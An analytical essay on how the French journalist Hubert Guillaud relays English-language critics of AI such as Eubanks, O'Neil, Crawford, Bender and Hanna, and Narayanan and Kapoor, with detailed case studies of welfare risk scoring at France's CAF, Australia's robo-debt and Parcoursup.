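# Hubert Guillaud's reading of English-language critics of AI

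## Who Guillaud is and how he reports English-language work

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about how digital systems affect the people who have to live with them. Much of his work presents English-language books, essays and press investigations to French readers. For many years he was editor-in-chief of InternetActu, an online magazine on technology and society, and an expert at the non-profit association that published it, the Fing (Fondation internet nouvelle génération). He was still editor when Berthier (2021) interviewed him for the Belgian magazine *Agir par la culture* (*Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?*), but had left the post by the April 2022 interview in Souveraine Tech's *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022). His readers include people who work with the systems he describes. ANAS, the French association of social workers,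 cites a February 2018 InternetActu article of his under the title "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm").

Guillaud now writes the site Dans les algorithmes ("Inside the algorithms"), which has sections for reviews ("Book-club"), reports on systems that put people at risk, and editorials. He also posts short reading notes on Seenthis, a French link-sharing network. In one, he summarises a test in which Microsoft Research gave 19 AI models 52 documents to edit. After about twenty instructions, between a quarter and a half of the content had degraded. In 2025 the Paris press La Fabrique published his book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society").

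Five English-language books cover much of what he writes about. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks investigated automated decisions about welfare, housing and child protection. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about the statistical models used to grade teachers, borrowers and job applicants; it came out in French in 2018 as *Algorithmes, la bombe à retardement*. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), in French *Contre-atlas de l'intelligence artificielle*, is about the minerals, labour and data that go into AI. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to distinguish AI that works from AI that cannot. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* (2025) against AI hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and serve those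 who sell AI.

These authors write about two kinds of system. One, predictive AI, forecasts what a person will do, or how a case will turn out, to inform a decision about that person. The software compares a new file with old files whose outcome is known and turns the resemblance into a number or a category. Scoring means giving people such numbers to rank them for checks, aid, a job or a place. La Vie des idées (2024), a French review of ideas, gives several examples: banks look up an applicant's credit score before they lend, employers use automatic hiring software, and states estimate the risk that a migrant is a terrorist or that a benefit claimant is a fraudster. The score describes how people with similar records behaved, so a loan applicant may be refused because of the behaviour of people who are nothing like them.

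Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code. A language model learns from an enormous body of writing which fragments of text tend to follow which, then composes a reply one fragment at a time. Guillaud explained such systems to his readers in *Dans le capitalisme des mots* (2026), his review of the researcher Frédéric Kaplan's essay *Dealers de mots*. Kaplan calls chatbots "simulators of discourse" and thinks they continue the statistical treatment of language that Google used to rank pages and sell advertising against words. The 2021 and 2022 interviews both took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Guillaud attacks "calculation" in them, he means databases, scores and predictive systems.

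### The politics he brings to his reading

Guillaud told Berthier in 2021 that digital tools had become "the very lever of neoliberalism", by which he meant a politics of austerity, cost-cutting and ever stricter control of people on benefits. The magazine, not Guillaud, wrote the line above the interview about the "deep symbiosis" of the neoliberal and digital projects. Some of his reasons for his view are better than others.

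He started with what the state chooses to automate. He said France builds systems to catch benefit fraud, which he put at 1 to 10 billion euros, but not tax fraud, which he put at 100 billion or more. He added that since 2016 there had been more convictions for benefit fraud than for tax fraud. He also cited an estimate by the charity Secours catholique that about 30% of entitlements go unclaimed, and asked why nobody used the same data to help people claim them. His claim about tax fraud is too strong, because the French tax administration has used data mining to pick audit targets since 2014. His question about unclaimed benefits is still a fair one, since an agency that knows enough about a household to suspect an overpayment often knows enough to notice an underpayment.

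Guillaud's next complaint was about the word "efficiency", which in his view nearly always means lower cost. An online yoga class costs less than a room, and a banking app less than thousands of advisers and their offices, so anyone who looks only at costs will always choose the online version. He would judge a welfare service by how generous it is and how many people it reaches. His best example is housing benefit, which France used to calculate yearly but switched to recalculating every three months. This keeps payments closer to current income, but it takes away the ability to plan, which a household living on 150 or 200 euros of housing aid needs most. As a counterexample, he remarked that digitising the highway-code test served to make the driving licence cheaper, which helps people with little money most.

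When benefit offices, town halls, police and schools link their databases, a mistake made in one place can cut a person off in several. On this point, Guillaud drew on the French sociologist Vincent Dubois, who has studied how public services share information to monitor claimants, and on the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud.

A year later, he turned from the state to companies, telling Souveraine Tech that everything in digital technology serves "a radicalisation of capitalism". His main example was Uber. The company treats couriers as independent contractors, which replaces labour law with a commercial contract and lowers its social contributions. Its software measures their working time and movements as finely as it can, while they do not learn what the customer paid. Investors accept losses for as long as it takes to dominate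 the market. Guillaud also pointed to tax avoidance, citing an estimate of 100 billion dollars over ten years for six American technology groups. His last example was scale, because automation lets companies live off transactions worth a hundredth of a euro if there are enough of them. None of these practices is new, but he argues that computing lets firms push each of them further than before.

The two interviews leave open whether the trouble lies in the technology or in those who own it. Guillaud said in both that technology is never neutral and serves ideologies, which suggests that a different politics could put it to different uses, and he ended the 2021 interview by calling for a left-wing programme able to do that. Yet in the same interview he called digital technology porous "by nature". He also quoted with approval Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep (*Contre l'alternumérisme*), who hold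 that citizens cannot take such technologies back, any more than they could run a nuclear power station as a cooperative. If Laïnae and Alep are right, a change of government will not be enough. Guillaud wanted both to redirect the technology and to refuse it, and did not say how much weight each should carry.

*Les algorithmes contre la société* develops this outlook at book length. Its general thesis is that the calculations administrations and companies use to sort people work against equality and rights because of the aims set for them, so better engineering alone would not fix the problem. Most of the cases are French, including the CAF (the local offices that pay family, housing and income benefits) and Parcoursup (the national platform through which school leavers apply to higher education). Guillaud was already relating arguments to French cases before the book. In 2022 he told Souveraine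 Tech that Crawford "shows very well" that AI is an industry of power, then immediately turned to the CAF's risk scores.

### The long review

In most of his reporting on English-language work, Guillaud presents another writer's argument in French and comments on it. He typically opens by saying who the author is and linking to the original. He then follows the argument from start to finish, alternating paraphrase with translated quotations, and adds links to press coverage and to earlier pieces on the site. Some sentences are in bold. The reading times listed on the site range from eight minutes to about half an hour.

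Guillaud's articles vary a good deal in how much of his own commentary they contain. There is very little in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie* (2026), which introduces *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a new book by JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine on union organising in the technology industry, and then presents three extracts from it. *Employés… à se remplacer* (2026) combines reporting by the *New York Times* and *Business Insider* on American workers who wear cameras so that robots can learn their jobs. The case against the practice comes from a nail technician, quoted in translation, who says that once the companies have captured the skill, "they no longer need you". Guillaud's choice of the quotation suggests that he agrees with it, but he presents the argument in her words rather than his own.

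### One article taken apart

On 8 October 2026 Guillaud published *Le travail intellectuel est-il en train de devenir vain ?* ("Is intellectual work becoming pointless?"), which relays an essay from the American magazine *Noema* by Aaron Horwath, director of AI at a technology company. Horwath argues that well-paid office workers had made a religion of their jobs. Much of the work was hollow, with roles that existed to support other roles, but people kept the faith because they did the work together and put thought into it. Now AI agents write the reports and build the presentations, while workers type requests and check the results. In his view, only the hollowness remains, which is why colleagues dream of pottery or a farm.

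Guillaud puts Horwath's own words, in French, in italics inside quotation marks, and he marks paraphrases with tags such as "explique Horwath" ("Horwath explains"). Many sentences have neither the italics nor a tag.

| What the article states | How Guillaud marks it | Whose view it is |
|---|---|---|
| A whole category of workers is losing faith in its career | "Pour lui" ("for him") | Horwath's, in Guillaud's words |
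| Colleagues talk of taking up pottery or disappearing to a farm | Italics in quotation marks | Horwath's |
| Knowledge workers are well paid, in sectors without any altruistic side | Nothing | Unclear |
| These jobs fulfil no useful function | A reference to the anthropologist David Graeber | Graeber's; unclear who brought him in |
| The cult of work exists to distract people from an inner void | Bold type, no name | Unclear; only the emphasis is plainly Guillaud's |
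| Like religion, the cult of work depends on faith in its logic | "Explique Horwath", then a quotation | Horwath's |
| AI agents now devise whole business strategies and marketing campaigns | Nothing | Probably Horwath's |
| AI takes people further from their work and from its value | "Estime Horwath" ("Horwath considers"), then a quotation | Horwath's |

The unclear rows contain the harshest judgements in the article. It matters whether an AI director is confessing that his own profession is empty or a journalist who has criticised the industry for years is saying so about him. "We were indispensable" appears outside quotation marks, and "we" could mean Horwath and his colleagues or everyone who works with their head. Graeber's name is followed by a quotation about elaborate presentations for projects that will never happen. Readers will naturally attribute it to him, but it is in italics,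 which elsewhere in the article usually mark Horwath's words.

The sentence on AI agents matters for a different reason. It is probably a paraphrase of Horwath, since it continues a passage of quotation about what the agents do, and in that case it doesn't commit Guillaud to anything. But the text doesn't rule out that the sentence is Guillaud's own. If it is, he is making a strong, unhedged claim about what the technology can do, even though he had published an article in November 2025 calling artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks) a conspiracy-minded delusion of the industry.

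The choice of essay and the framing are certainly Guillaud's own. The question in the *Noema* essay's URL is why everyone in tech is so sad. Guillaud broadens this complaint from inside one industry into a question about intellectual work as a whole, and in the line under his title he wonders what will be left of that work if the "opium" of self-realisation collapses. Anyone with good English can settle most of the doubtful attributions by following his link and comparing the two texts, but the readers who depend on him most cannot.

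### Where his own opinion shows

Guillaud puts in bold what he finds important, so bold type is an unreliable guide to his own opinions. In his review of Kaplan, for example, he bolded a sentence that opens with "Pour Kaplan" and sets out Kaplan's view of Google's business. His choice of books also mostly shows what he finds important, and he doesn't necessarily agree with all of a book when he doesn't mention its weaknesses.

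Praise or blame in Guillaud's own voice is better evidence of his views. In *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech* (2026), he reviewed *La sommation technologique*, an essay by the French critic Irénée Régnauld published by La Fabrique, which also publishes Guillaud. He endorsed the essay, writing that Régnauld puts criticism of technology back "where it ought to be", beyond the simplifications of both enthusiasts and opponents.

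A month later he wrote a first-person editorial, *IA : un conflit de classe* (2026), which he began by admitting that his reading of the world is "sometimes a little binary". He then argued that attitudes to AI divide by class, with supporters at the top of society and opponents at the bottom, as if AI had become the ideology of the upper classes. The thesis is clearly his own, but much of the support for it is reported from other people, sometimes through several intermediaries. For example, he takes the activist Saul Levin's views from an interview that Andrew Cockburn published in *Harper's Magazine*.

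One of these borrowings, a Gallup survey, fits the thesis badly. It found that American opposition to nearby data centres does not vary significantly with age, ethnic origin, education, income or how urban an area is. Guillaud uses it to show that the conflict is between the top and the bottom and cuts across party and generation. But similar opposition at every level of income and education is evidence against a class divide, at least as sociologists usually measure class. Levin's "top" might be a group of executives and investors too small for a poll to pick up, but that would be narrower than the editorial's claim that the highest occupational categories in general support AI.

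## Scoring the poor: Eubanks and O'Neil applied to France

Guillaud published "L'austérité est un algorithme", the article of his that French social workers cite, in InternetActu on 6 February 2018. The title is a literal translation of "Austerity Is an Algorithm", Gillian Terzis's 2017 essay in the American magazine *Logic*, so Guillaud was almost certainly relaying Terzis. The essay is about Australia's robo-debt affair. Five days before Guillaud's article, the writer Cory Doctorow had called that affair a textbook example of the "digital poorhouse", Eubanks's name for automated welfare. North Coast Voices' *CENTRELINK ROBO-DEBT* (2018) reprints Doctorow's post beside long extracts from Terzis.

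In July 2016 Centrelink, the Australian benefits agency, began comparing the fortnightly earnings that claimants had declared with the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office. *Artificial Administration in Action*, from Administrative Law Matters, explains that when a claimant could not supply the missing details, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits and truthfully declared no earnings, would be assigned an income of 1,000 dollars a fortnight for the whole year. The claimant would therefore seem to have hidden income for thirteen fortnights, and the agency would demand its money back. Terzis reported that the software could produce 20,000 debt notices in a week, that cautious estimates put the error rate at 20%, and that claimants had 21 days to prove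 their innocence. One man's bill of 4,500 dollars later fell to 65 dollars. According to Moynihan's *Robodebt*, a federal court ruled the policy unlawful, and the government agreed to a settlement of 1.8 billion dollars.

Robo-debt, as Australians called it, combined bad arithmetic with a rule that made claimants disprove the result, and it involved no forecasting. France has had such debts too. In *How French welfare services are creating 'robo-debt'*, the journalist Inland (2021) described contesting a debt that an automated system at the benefits office had raised against her. The CAF's risk score, which Guillaud mentioned in 2022, works differently, and the two American books are a better guide to it. However, no review of either book by Guillaud has been found, nor any discussion of them in *Les algorithmes contre la société*.

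### Eubanks's three cases

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks argues that data systems for welfare, which officials like to call disruptive, are an "expansion and continuation" of a punitive way of managing poverty that goes back to the county poorhouses of the 1820s. She supports this with three investigations.

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth more than a billion dollars with companies led by IBM to process applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Call centres and an online form replaced caseworkers who had followed a family from start to finish. The state could close a file for "failure to cooperate" over a missing signature or a late page. Between 2006 and 2008 it refused more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before automation. Omega Young lost her Medicaid after she missed an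 appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She died in March 2009, the day before her appeal succeeded. The governor cancelled the contract that autumn.

Los Angeles used a questionnaire to decide which homeless people should get housing first. It covered health, drug use, violence, self-harm and sex work, and produced a score from 1 to 17. A high score qualified a person for permanent housing with support, a middling one for a temporary rent subsidy at best, and a low one for no housing help. The county had about 58,000 homeless people in 2017. By then the system had surveyed more than 30,000 people and matched fewer than 10,000 of them with housing or related help. Those who got nothing had still given up intimate information, some of which the police could access. Eubanks accepts that the ranking helped some of the people in the worst condition, but objects that it didn't add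 any housing.

Only the third case involves a forecast. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has run a model on calls that report possible child abuse or neglect. The model uses county records on benefits, addiction treatment, mental health, jail and earlier child-protection cases to give the family a score from 1 to 20. If the score is above a set level, the county investigates unless a supervisor objects. The records come mostly from public services, so a family that pays for private therapy and a nanny appears in them far less than one that relies on the county. Data & Society's *Databite No. 106*, which presents a talk by Eubanks, mentions a Pennsylvania family "in daily fear of losing their daughter" because they fit a statistical profile.

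Eubanks is wrong that the Allegheny model would have made 3,633 incorrect predictions on the 15,139 reports of 2016. She gets this figure by taking the model to be 76% accurate, but the 76% is how often the model gives a higher score to a child whom the county later removed from home than to a child whom it did not. The number of errors depends on where the county sets its threshold. Her better argument is that the model predicts outcomes that depend on how neighbours and officials behave. Agencies rarely observe abuse directly, so the designers had the model predict two substitutes, another call about the same child and the county's decision to place the child in care. Callers in Allegheny reported Black and biracial families far more often than white ones.

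Officials in all three places told Eubanks that nobody can see inside a caseworker's head, whereas data tools increase transparency and reduce discrimination. *Humans as blackboxes, machines as transparent* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes this defence from her book. Eubanks finds it "deeply troubling" to treat people as unknowable and machines as transparent, but she also acknowledges human bias. In a passage quoted in *How machine learning veils human bias* (Carrigan, 2019), she traces bias in child welfare back to the nineteenth-century "orphan trains", which took large numbers of Catholic children from their families. Her case against the tools therefore can't rest on a return to the old caseworker. It is strongest in Indiana, where automation removed the person who could have telephoned Omega Young.

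### O'Neil's test and the feedback loop

Kaufmann (2018), in *Cathy O'Neil : « Les algorithmes exacerbent les inégalités »*, recounts that O'Neil was an analyst on Wall Street and was struck by the part mathematical models played in the crash of 2008. In her book, she asks of any model whether the people it judges can see how it works (opacity), whether it reaches enough of them to shape their lives (scale), and whether it hurts them (damage). She calls a model that fails all three tests a "weapon of math destruction".

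O'Neil's opening example is a scoring system for teachers in Washington. The city compared pupils' test results with the results a model expected and credited or blamed the teacher for the difference. In 2011 it dismissed 206 teachers with low overall scores, including Sarah Wysocki, whose head teacher and pupils' parents thought highly of her. One class is a tiny sample, and Wysocki suspected that cheating had inflated her pupils' marks the year before. She could get no usable explanation of the calculation, and the city never learned whether it had dismissed good teachers.

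O'Neil describes that last failure as a missing or poisoned feedback loop. A sound model gets corrected when it is wrong, but a harmful one helps create the facts that appear to confirm it. For example, when an employer turns down an applicant because of a poor credit record, the applicant falls further behind on the bills and the record gets worse.

The same thing can happen with benefit checks. Suppose an agency pays two groups of 1,000 households, and 10% of the files in each group contain an error. On a hunch, the agency checks 80 files in the first group and 20 in the second, and finds eight errors in the first and two in the second. If it divides next year's 100 checks in proportion to the errors found, it will again check 80 files in the first group and 20 in the second, and its records will still show that four in five errors come from the first group.

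Dividing errors by checks gives 10% in both cases, which is a reason to drop the hunch. But even error rates are misleading if inspectors look harder at files marked as suspicious. If they then find errors in 15% of those files, the count becomes twelve against two. In France, a question to the government published by the Assemblée nationale included the complaint that a high score almost obliges CAF inspectors to find something irregular.

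### How the CAF picks households to check

The Cnaf, the national fund above the local CAFs, has scored households to select them for checks since 2010. In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question to the minister, the deputy Couturier explained that an older version of the model gave each household characteristic a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The software added up the coefficients and converted the total into a risk between 0 and 1.

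Like any standard logistic regression, the model converts a total of *x* into a risk of 1/(1 + e^−x). A household with a total of −3 has a risk of about 5%. One more characteristic with the top coefficient of +0.89 raises it to 11%, and a second raises it to 23%. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), low income, unemployment, minimum income benefit and disability benefit all raise the score. None of these has to be decisive alone, but the first three tend to occur together, so their effects add up for the same households.

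La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, says the system reaches more than 32 million people, nearly half the population, and produces more than 13 million scores a month. Le Monde's *Une mère isolée et précaire fragilisée par un contrôle ciblé* (2023) reported that high scores triggered nearly 70% of home checks, which were carried out by some 700 inspectors, and that the CAF never mentioned the score in its letters. The mother in the story, Juliette, believed she had been unlucky in a random draw.

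A new model came into use in January 2026, after a reform of how people declare their income. Claimants used to fill in a blank form every quarter, but, as the Cnaf explains in its technical note, the form now arrives already filled in with data from employers and social agencies. The score covers two years that span the change, so the Cnaf calculates separate scores for the periods before and after it and weights them by length. In March 2026, a year after the change, each period counted for about half. The earlier period drops out in March 2027.

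The new forms also gave Cnaf a new reason to suspect claimants. Cnaf (2025) found that when a household reports income 150 euros below the state's figure on at least two quarterly forms, its risk of landing in the target group goes up 2.9 times, according to the minutes of its ethics committee. Such reports are rare and mostly mistaken, according to the same minutes, which is a reasonable statistical ground for checking them. But a claimant who rightly disputes the state's figures also becomes more likely to get a visit.

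### The case before the Conseil d'État

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and ANAS, brought case no. 498440 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They asked it, on grounds of data protection and discrimination, to annul the Cnaf's refusal to abandon the score. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. No ruling was known as of early December 2026.

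The Cnaf argues that the score helps inspectors choose files and does not itself cut anyone's benefits. In presenting the new model, Cnaf (2026) described it as an aid to decisions. Inconsistencies in the records and outside reports can also trigger a check. Checks can also work in the claimant's favour. In older testimony to an Assemblée nationale inquiry into benefit fraud, a speaker for the system said that checks of all kinds found 1.2 billion euros of anomalies a year, of which 300 million went back to recipients. The Cnaf has also drawn up a charter for its algorithms and set up an ethics committee that includes users' associations and outside experts.

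It has been more transparent than most of the American agencies in either book. It has published the programs and the coefficients of the new model, as the claimants acknowledge in their filing. But La Quadrature du Net and its allies argue in the same filing that the variables still amount to direct discrimination. Publishing the model doesn't refute that charge and, if anything, has given the claimants better evidence, since they can now point to each variable and its weight.

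They have fewer arguments against the model's accuracy, and perhaps don't need them. Benefits that depend on quarterly income and household circumstances are paid incorrectly more often than flat payments, through no fault of the recipients, so a model that predicts errors well will pick out people on those benefits. The court has to decide whether finding more errors per visit is a proportionate reason to send inspectors mainly to poorer households, and the model's accuracy can't settle that.

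The Cnaf reported 29.2 million checks in 2025 and 508.8 million euros of detected fraud, up from 449.2 million the year before. Seven hundred inspectors could have made only a small part of those checks, so most must have been automatic comparisons of records. The fraud total doesn't show how much the score found, or how much the same inspectors would have found by visiting households at random.

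The Cnaf's own advisers have raised the obvious alternative, random selection. The minutes of an ethics committee working group record a warning that a debate on random checks would be hard to avoid (Cnaf, 2025). The group also doubted that a human inspector is a sufficient safeguard. If the score in practice determines who is checked, a court may treat it as an automated decision, which European data law restricts. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned this way in 2023 about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. Deputies have also proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would make checks random unless the CAF had specific information suggesting fraud.

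Another dispute is about where that information comes from. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) went to court over the protocols that let police and benefit offices exchange information, after revealing that CAFs were checking people at the request of the police. Guillaud had warned about such linked databases in 2021. Replacing scored checks with random selection would not change this practice.

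### Which arguments survive in France

Indiana is the weakest parallel, because a private contractor's system there closed the files of people who urgently needed help. The CAF, a public body, produces its own score, and a household with a high score keeps its benefits unless a check leads to a different decision. Los Angeles doesn't fit family benefits well either, because the CAF pays everyone who qualifies and doesn't have to ration a fixed number of places. Eubanks's history is also American, and French family benefits don't descend from the county poorhouse. France built its modern family benefits after 1945 as a broad system that includes the middle class.

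Allegheny is much closer, since officials in both places use a score to decide whom to investigate. The French case is even clearer in one respect, because Allegheny's records contain little about better-off families, whereas the CAF also pays family allowances to households that are not poor. Rich and poor are in the same files, and the model still ranks the poor as riskier. But French benefit files don't record race, so critics of the CAF have to argue from income, disability and family situation. American researchers could compare Black and white defendants, as ProPublica did in an investigation of the Compas reoffending score that Guillaud (2026) retells in *Auditer l'IA*.

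Lacheret (2018) was an early French advocate of Eubanks's argument about lost discretion. *La société des algorithmes* cites Eubanks's three cases and argues that automatic procedures in French welfare take power from social workers, many of them from working-class families, and give it to programmers and researchers. This is true of choosing whom to check, but less so of the check itself, which an inspector still carries out.

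O'Neil's criterion of scale plainly applies. So does damage, if an intrusive home visit counts as harm even when the inspector finds nothing. The CAF model has become less opaque since her book came out. Anyone with the skill can now read it, and La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control* says that French administrations must disclose a person's score and explain it on request. American federal law gives claimants no such general right. But the French right is of little use to someone like Juliette, who didn't know she had a score.

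The feedback loop is harder to judge. An Assemblée nationale report on housing benefit found that choosing checks by risk prevents the CAFs from collecting reliable data on fraud in that benefit, which is the problem in the numerical example above. But the Cnaf separately surveys randomly chosen households, and a model trained on such a sample avoids the loop.

The danger looks greater at France Travail, the public employment service. Leclerc reported in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi* (July 2026) that the agency was scoring job seekers with a model trained on 60,000 past checks. If staff chose people to check because they already seemed suspect, the model has learned the staff's suspicions along with the facts. According to 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026), the tool uses 26 criteria and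 is still being tested, but could eventually cover more than six million people a month.

The CAF evidence also raises problems for Guillaud's criticisms. He remarks in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026) that calculations are faulty more often than not, but the strongest complaint against the CAF score would stand even if the score found errors very well. In 2021 he complained that nobody used the same data to help people claim what they were owed. This needs updating because the Cnaf says it now uses its data to target campaigns for unclaimed benefits, notably the top-up for low-paid workers. Comparing its spending on these campaigns with its spending on checks would be a fairer test of the priorities he criticised.

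### Parcoursup

The French publisher's summary of O'Neil's book, reproduced in the Médiathèque de Sainte-Luce's *Algorithmes, la bombe à retardement*, opens with the question of who chooses your university. The question was topical for French school leavers in 2018, when the university admissions platform Parcoursup opened. Introducing his interview with Guillaud in 2021, Berthier listed school guidance alongside benefits as part of a "délire calculatoire" (a frenzy of calculation).

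Parcoursup has no single national score. Each selective or oversubscribed course ranks its own applicants, often with a spreadsheet that weights their marks, and the platform sends out offers in that order, adjusted for quotas such as the one for scholarship holders. A student who ranks low for one course may do well at another. This limits what O'Neil calls scale, although courses that rely on the same marks will often reject the same people. Opacity was a serious problem at first, because universities could keep their local formulas secret. In 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel required them to publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms.

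Eubanks's argument about Los Angeles fits course admissions, though it fits French family benefits badly. A course with 100 places and 1,000 applicants has to reject 900 of them, and a fairer formula only changes which ones.

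## Is AI a fraud, an extractive industry or a normal technology?

The CAF's risk score and a chatbot have little in common, but people call both AI. The three other books give different accounts of what, if anything, the name refers to. Crawford sees AI as an industry and studies it as one might study oil or mining. Bender and Hanna think "AI" is a sales pitch for several unrelated kinds of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some products work and others can't, and that even those that work will change society slowly.

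### Minerals, labour and data

Crawford's best-known line is that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. The Geneva Observer's review of her book *Atlas of AI* quotes her description of AI as "made from natural resources, fuel, human labor, infrastructures, logistics, histories, and classifications".

Much of the book follows the supply chain. Crawford visits a lithium mine in Nevada, because batteries need lithium, and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where software sets the pace of work. She also examines the collections of photographs that researchers used to teach computers to recognise faces and objects. One consists of American police mug shots, whose subjects had no say in how they were used. Another, ImageNet, contained millions of pictures from the internet, which low-paid online workers sorted into categories. The categories for people included "loser" and "kleptomaniac". A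 model trained on such labels inherits them. The French bookseller Lavoisier makes this point in its summary, *Contre-atlas de l'intelligence artificielle*, when it refers to "indelible" marks from early databases.

In all these places, a company gets something valuable and other people bear much of the cost. According to Philobiblon's *Notes from Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI*, Crawford writes that mining has only ever been profitable because mining companies don't have to account for its true costs, such as environmental damage and illness. She wants the same costs counted for AI.

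Her historical example is gutta-percha, a tree latex that insulated the first undersea telegraph cables. According to her figures, as repeated in the Italian magazine Doppiozero, a mature tree gave about 300 grams, the transatlantic cable of 1857 needed some 250 tonnes, and a single tonne took around 900,000 trunks. The last figure can't be right. At 300 grams a tree, a tonne takes about 3,300 trees and 250 tonnes take about 830,000, so 900,000 is probably the number for the whole cable. Her example still holds, since one cable required that many trees.

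Crawford's argument doesn't depend on AI failing. A system that did everything its makers promised would still need chips, electricity and people to label data, and probably more of them because more customers would want it. The argument's weak point is that cars and telephones also need mines and badly paid labour. Part of her answer is that a small group of similar people in a few cities makes the design decisions, and their ways of sorting the world then spread to everyone else.

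It is unclear whether Guillaud ever reviewed Crawford's book at length. When he praised Crawford in 2022, he singled out power. The book's English subtitle begins with "Power", but the subtitle of Laurent Bury's French translation, *Contre-atlas de l'intelligence artificielle* (Crawford, 2022), mentions only the "political, social and environmental costs" of AI.

Guillaud's 2026 articles contain newer material for Crawford's argument. In his report on workers who wear cameras, he describes Dre Wooden, a hairdresser near Dallas who puts on a vest with five cameras every day. Customers pay Wooden for the haircut and a data company pays for the recording, which others then annotate so that robots can learn from it. One platform, Shift, reportedly pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for such recordings. This is the extraction of labour and data that Crawford describes, but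 Wooden agreed to it and is rather pleased with the deal, whereas the people in the mug shots never agreed to anything. Virginia Gutierrez, a nail technician in the same article, earns more than the minimum wage from her recordings but complains that the pay is far below what the data is worth to the company. A higher fee might settle her complaint, but it couldn't resolve the problem with the mug shots.

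For language, Guillaud relies on Kaplan. In the review of *Dealers de mots*, Guillaud writes that a few companies have taken over all our discourse and built up capital that they only have to sell back to us. The sentence doesn't attribute this claim to Kaplan, though it closely follows the book's thesis. The argument resembles Crawford's, but it is slightly odd as economics, since people still have their words after a company copies them, unlike lithium that has been mined.

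### A name for selling things

Bender and Hanna object first to the term "artificial intelligence". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. McCarthy needed a label that would tie together unlike problems, appeal to a funder and distinguish the project from Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field of cybernetics. He and his colleagues conjectured that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender argues that by calling this a conjecture, they avoided having to support it.

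The label "AI" now covers software that predicts the shape of proteins, plays Go, translates, recommends films and writes text. It also covers systems whose makers say they can identify criminals from photographs of faces. Bender argues that success in one of these areas makes the others seem more credible. A buyer who has read about the protein software may be more willing to believe the claim about criminals, although the software is no evidence for it.

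Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* mostly targets chatbots. They argue that a language model produces likely sequences of words and that readers supply the meaning, as they habitually do with any fluent text. The con is how companies and managers use this illusion. A manager who says that software can do a job has a reason to cut staff or pay, whether or not the software can do it. For example, in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States announced the closure of its helpline soon after the staff had voted to unionise, and pointed callers to a chatbot. It had to withdraw the chatbot for giving out dieting advice.

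A French review, "IA, la grande escroquerie" ("AI, the great swindle"), calls the book a "synthèse très documentée" (a very well-documented synthesis) that could be mistaken for a polemic. Guillaud is probably the reviewer, because the text reads like his other book reviews, down to an introductory line that ends with "Lecture". But the repost of its opening on the free-software site LinuxFr (SpaceFox, 2025, *IA, la grande escroquerie*) doesn't name him. The reviewer praises the book's documentation directly but attributes the statement that AI is a means "to pick everyone else's pockets" to its authors, with the tag "expliquent les autrices" ("the authors explain").

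The India Forum's review, *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), is less enthusiastic. The reviewer values the attack on corporate claims but finds that Bender and Hanna give an unbalanced picture of the field by giving too little recognition to real advances in machine learning. This criticism is fair and has become more serious since the review was published.

### Products that work and products that can't

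Narayanan and Kapoor share Bender's complaint about the word "AI". SSIR's *AI Snake Oil* reproduces their comparison with a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bikes and spacecraft. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. But Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion differs from Bender's, as they want to distinguish between kinds of AI and expect some to be useful. Shaastra's *Good AI, bad AI*, an Indian review, describes them as "net-positive" about AI, a description that would not fit Bender and Hanna.

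They are hardest on predictive AI. According to Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI*, their core argument is that some tools in hiring, lending and criminal justice don't work at all. Narayanan had already argued this in a talk summarised in *How to detect AI snake oil* (2019), where he said that for predicting social outcomes, AI "is not substantially better than manual scoring using just ...".

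The best evidence for this is the Fragile Families Challenge. Its organisers gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about some 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and almost none in evictions. They did only slightly better than a formula with four variables.

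Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI Snake Oil* that even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision. They cite a study of pneumonia patients in which those with asthma died less often than the others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on hospital records therefore rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A hospital that relied on the model to decide whom to send home would deny them the care that had lowered their death rate. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that secret criteria encourage people to game them. German journalists found that a bookshelf in the background changed the personality scores that one company's software gave to people in video interviews.

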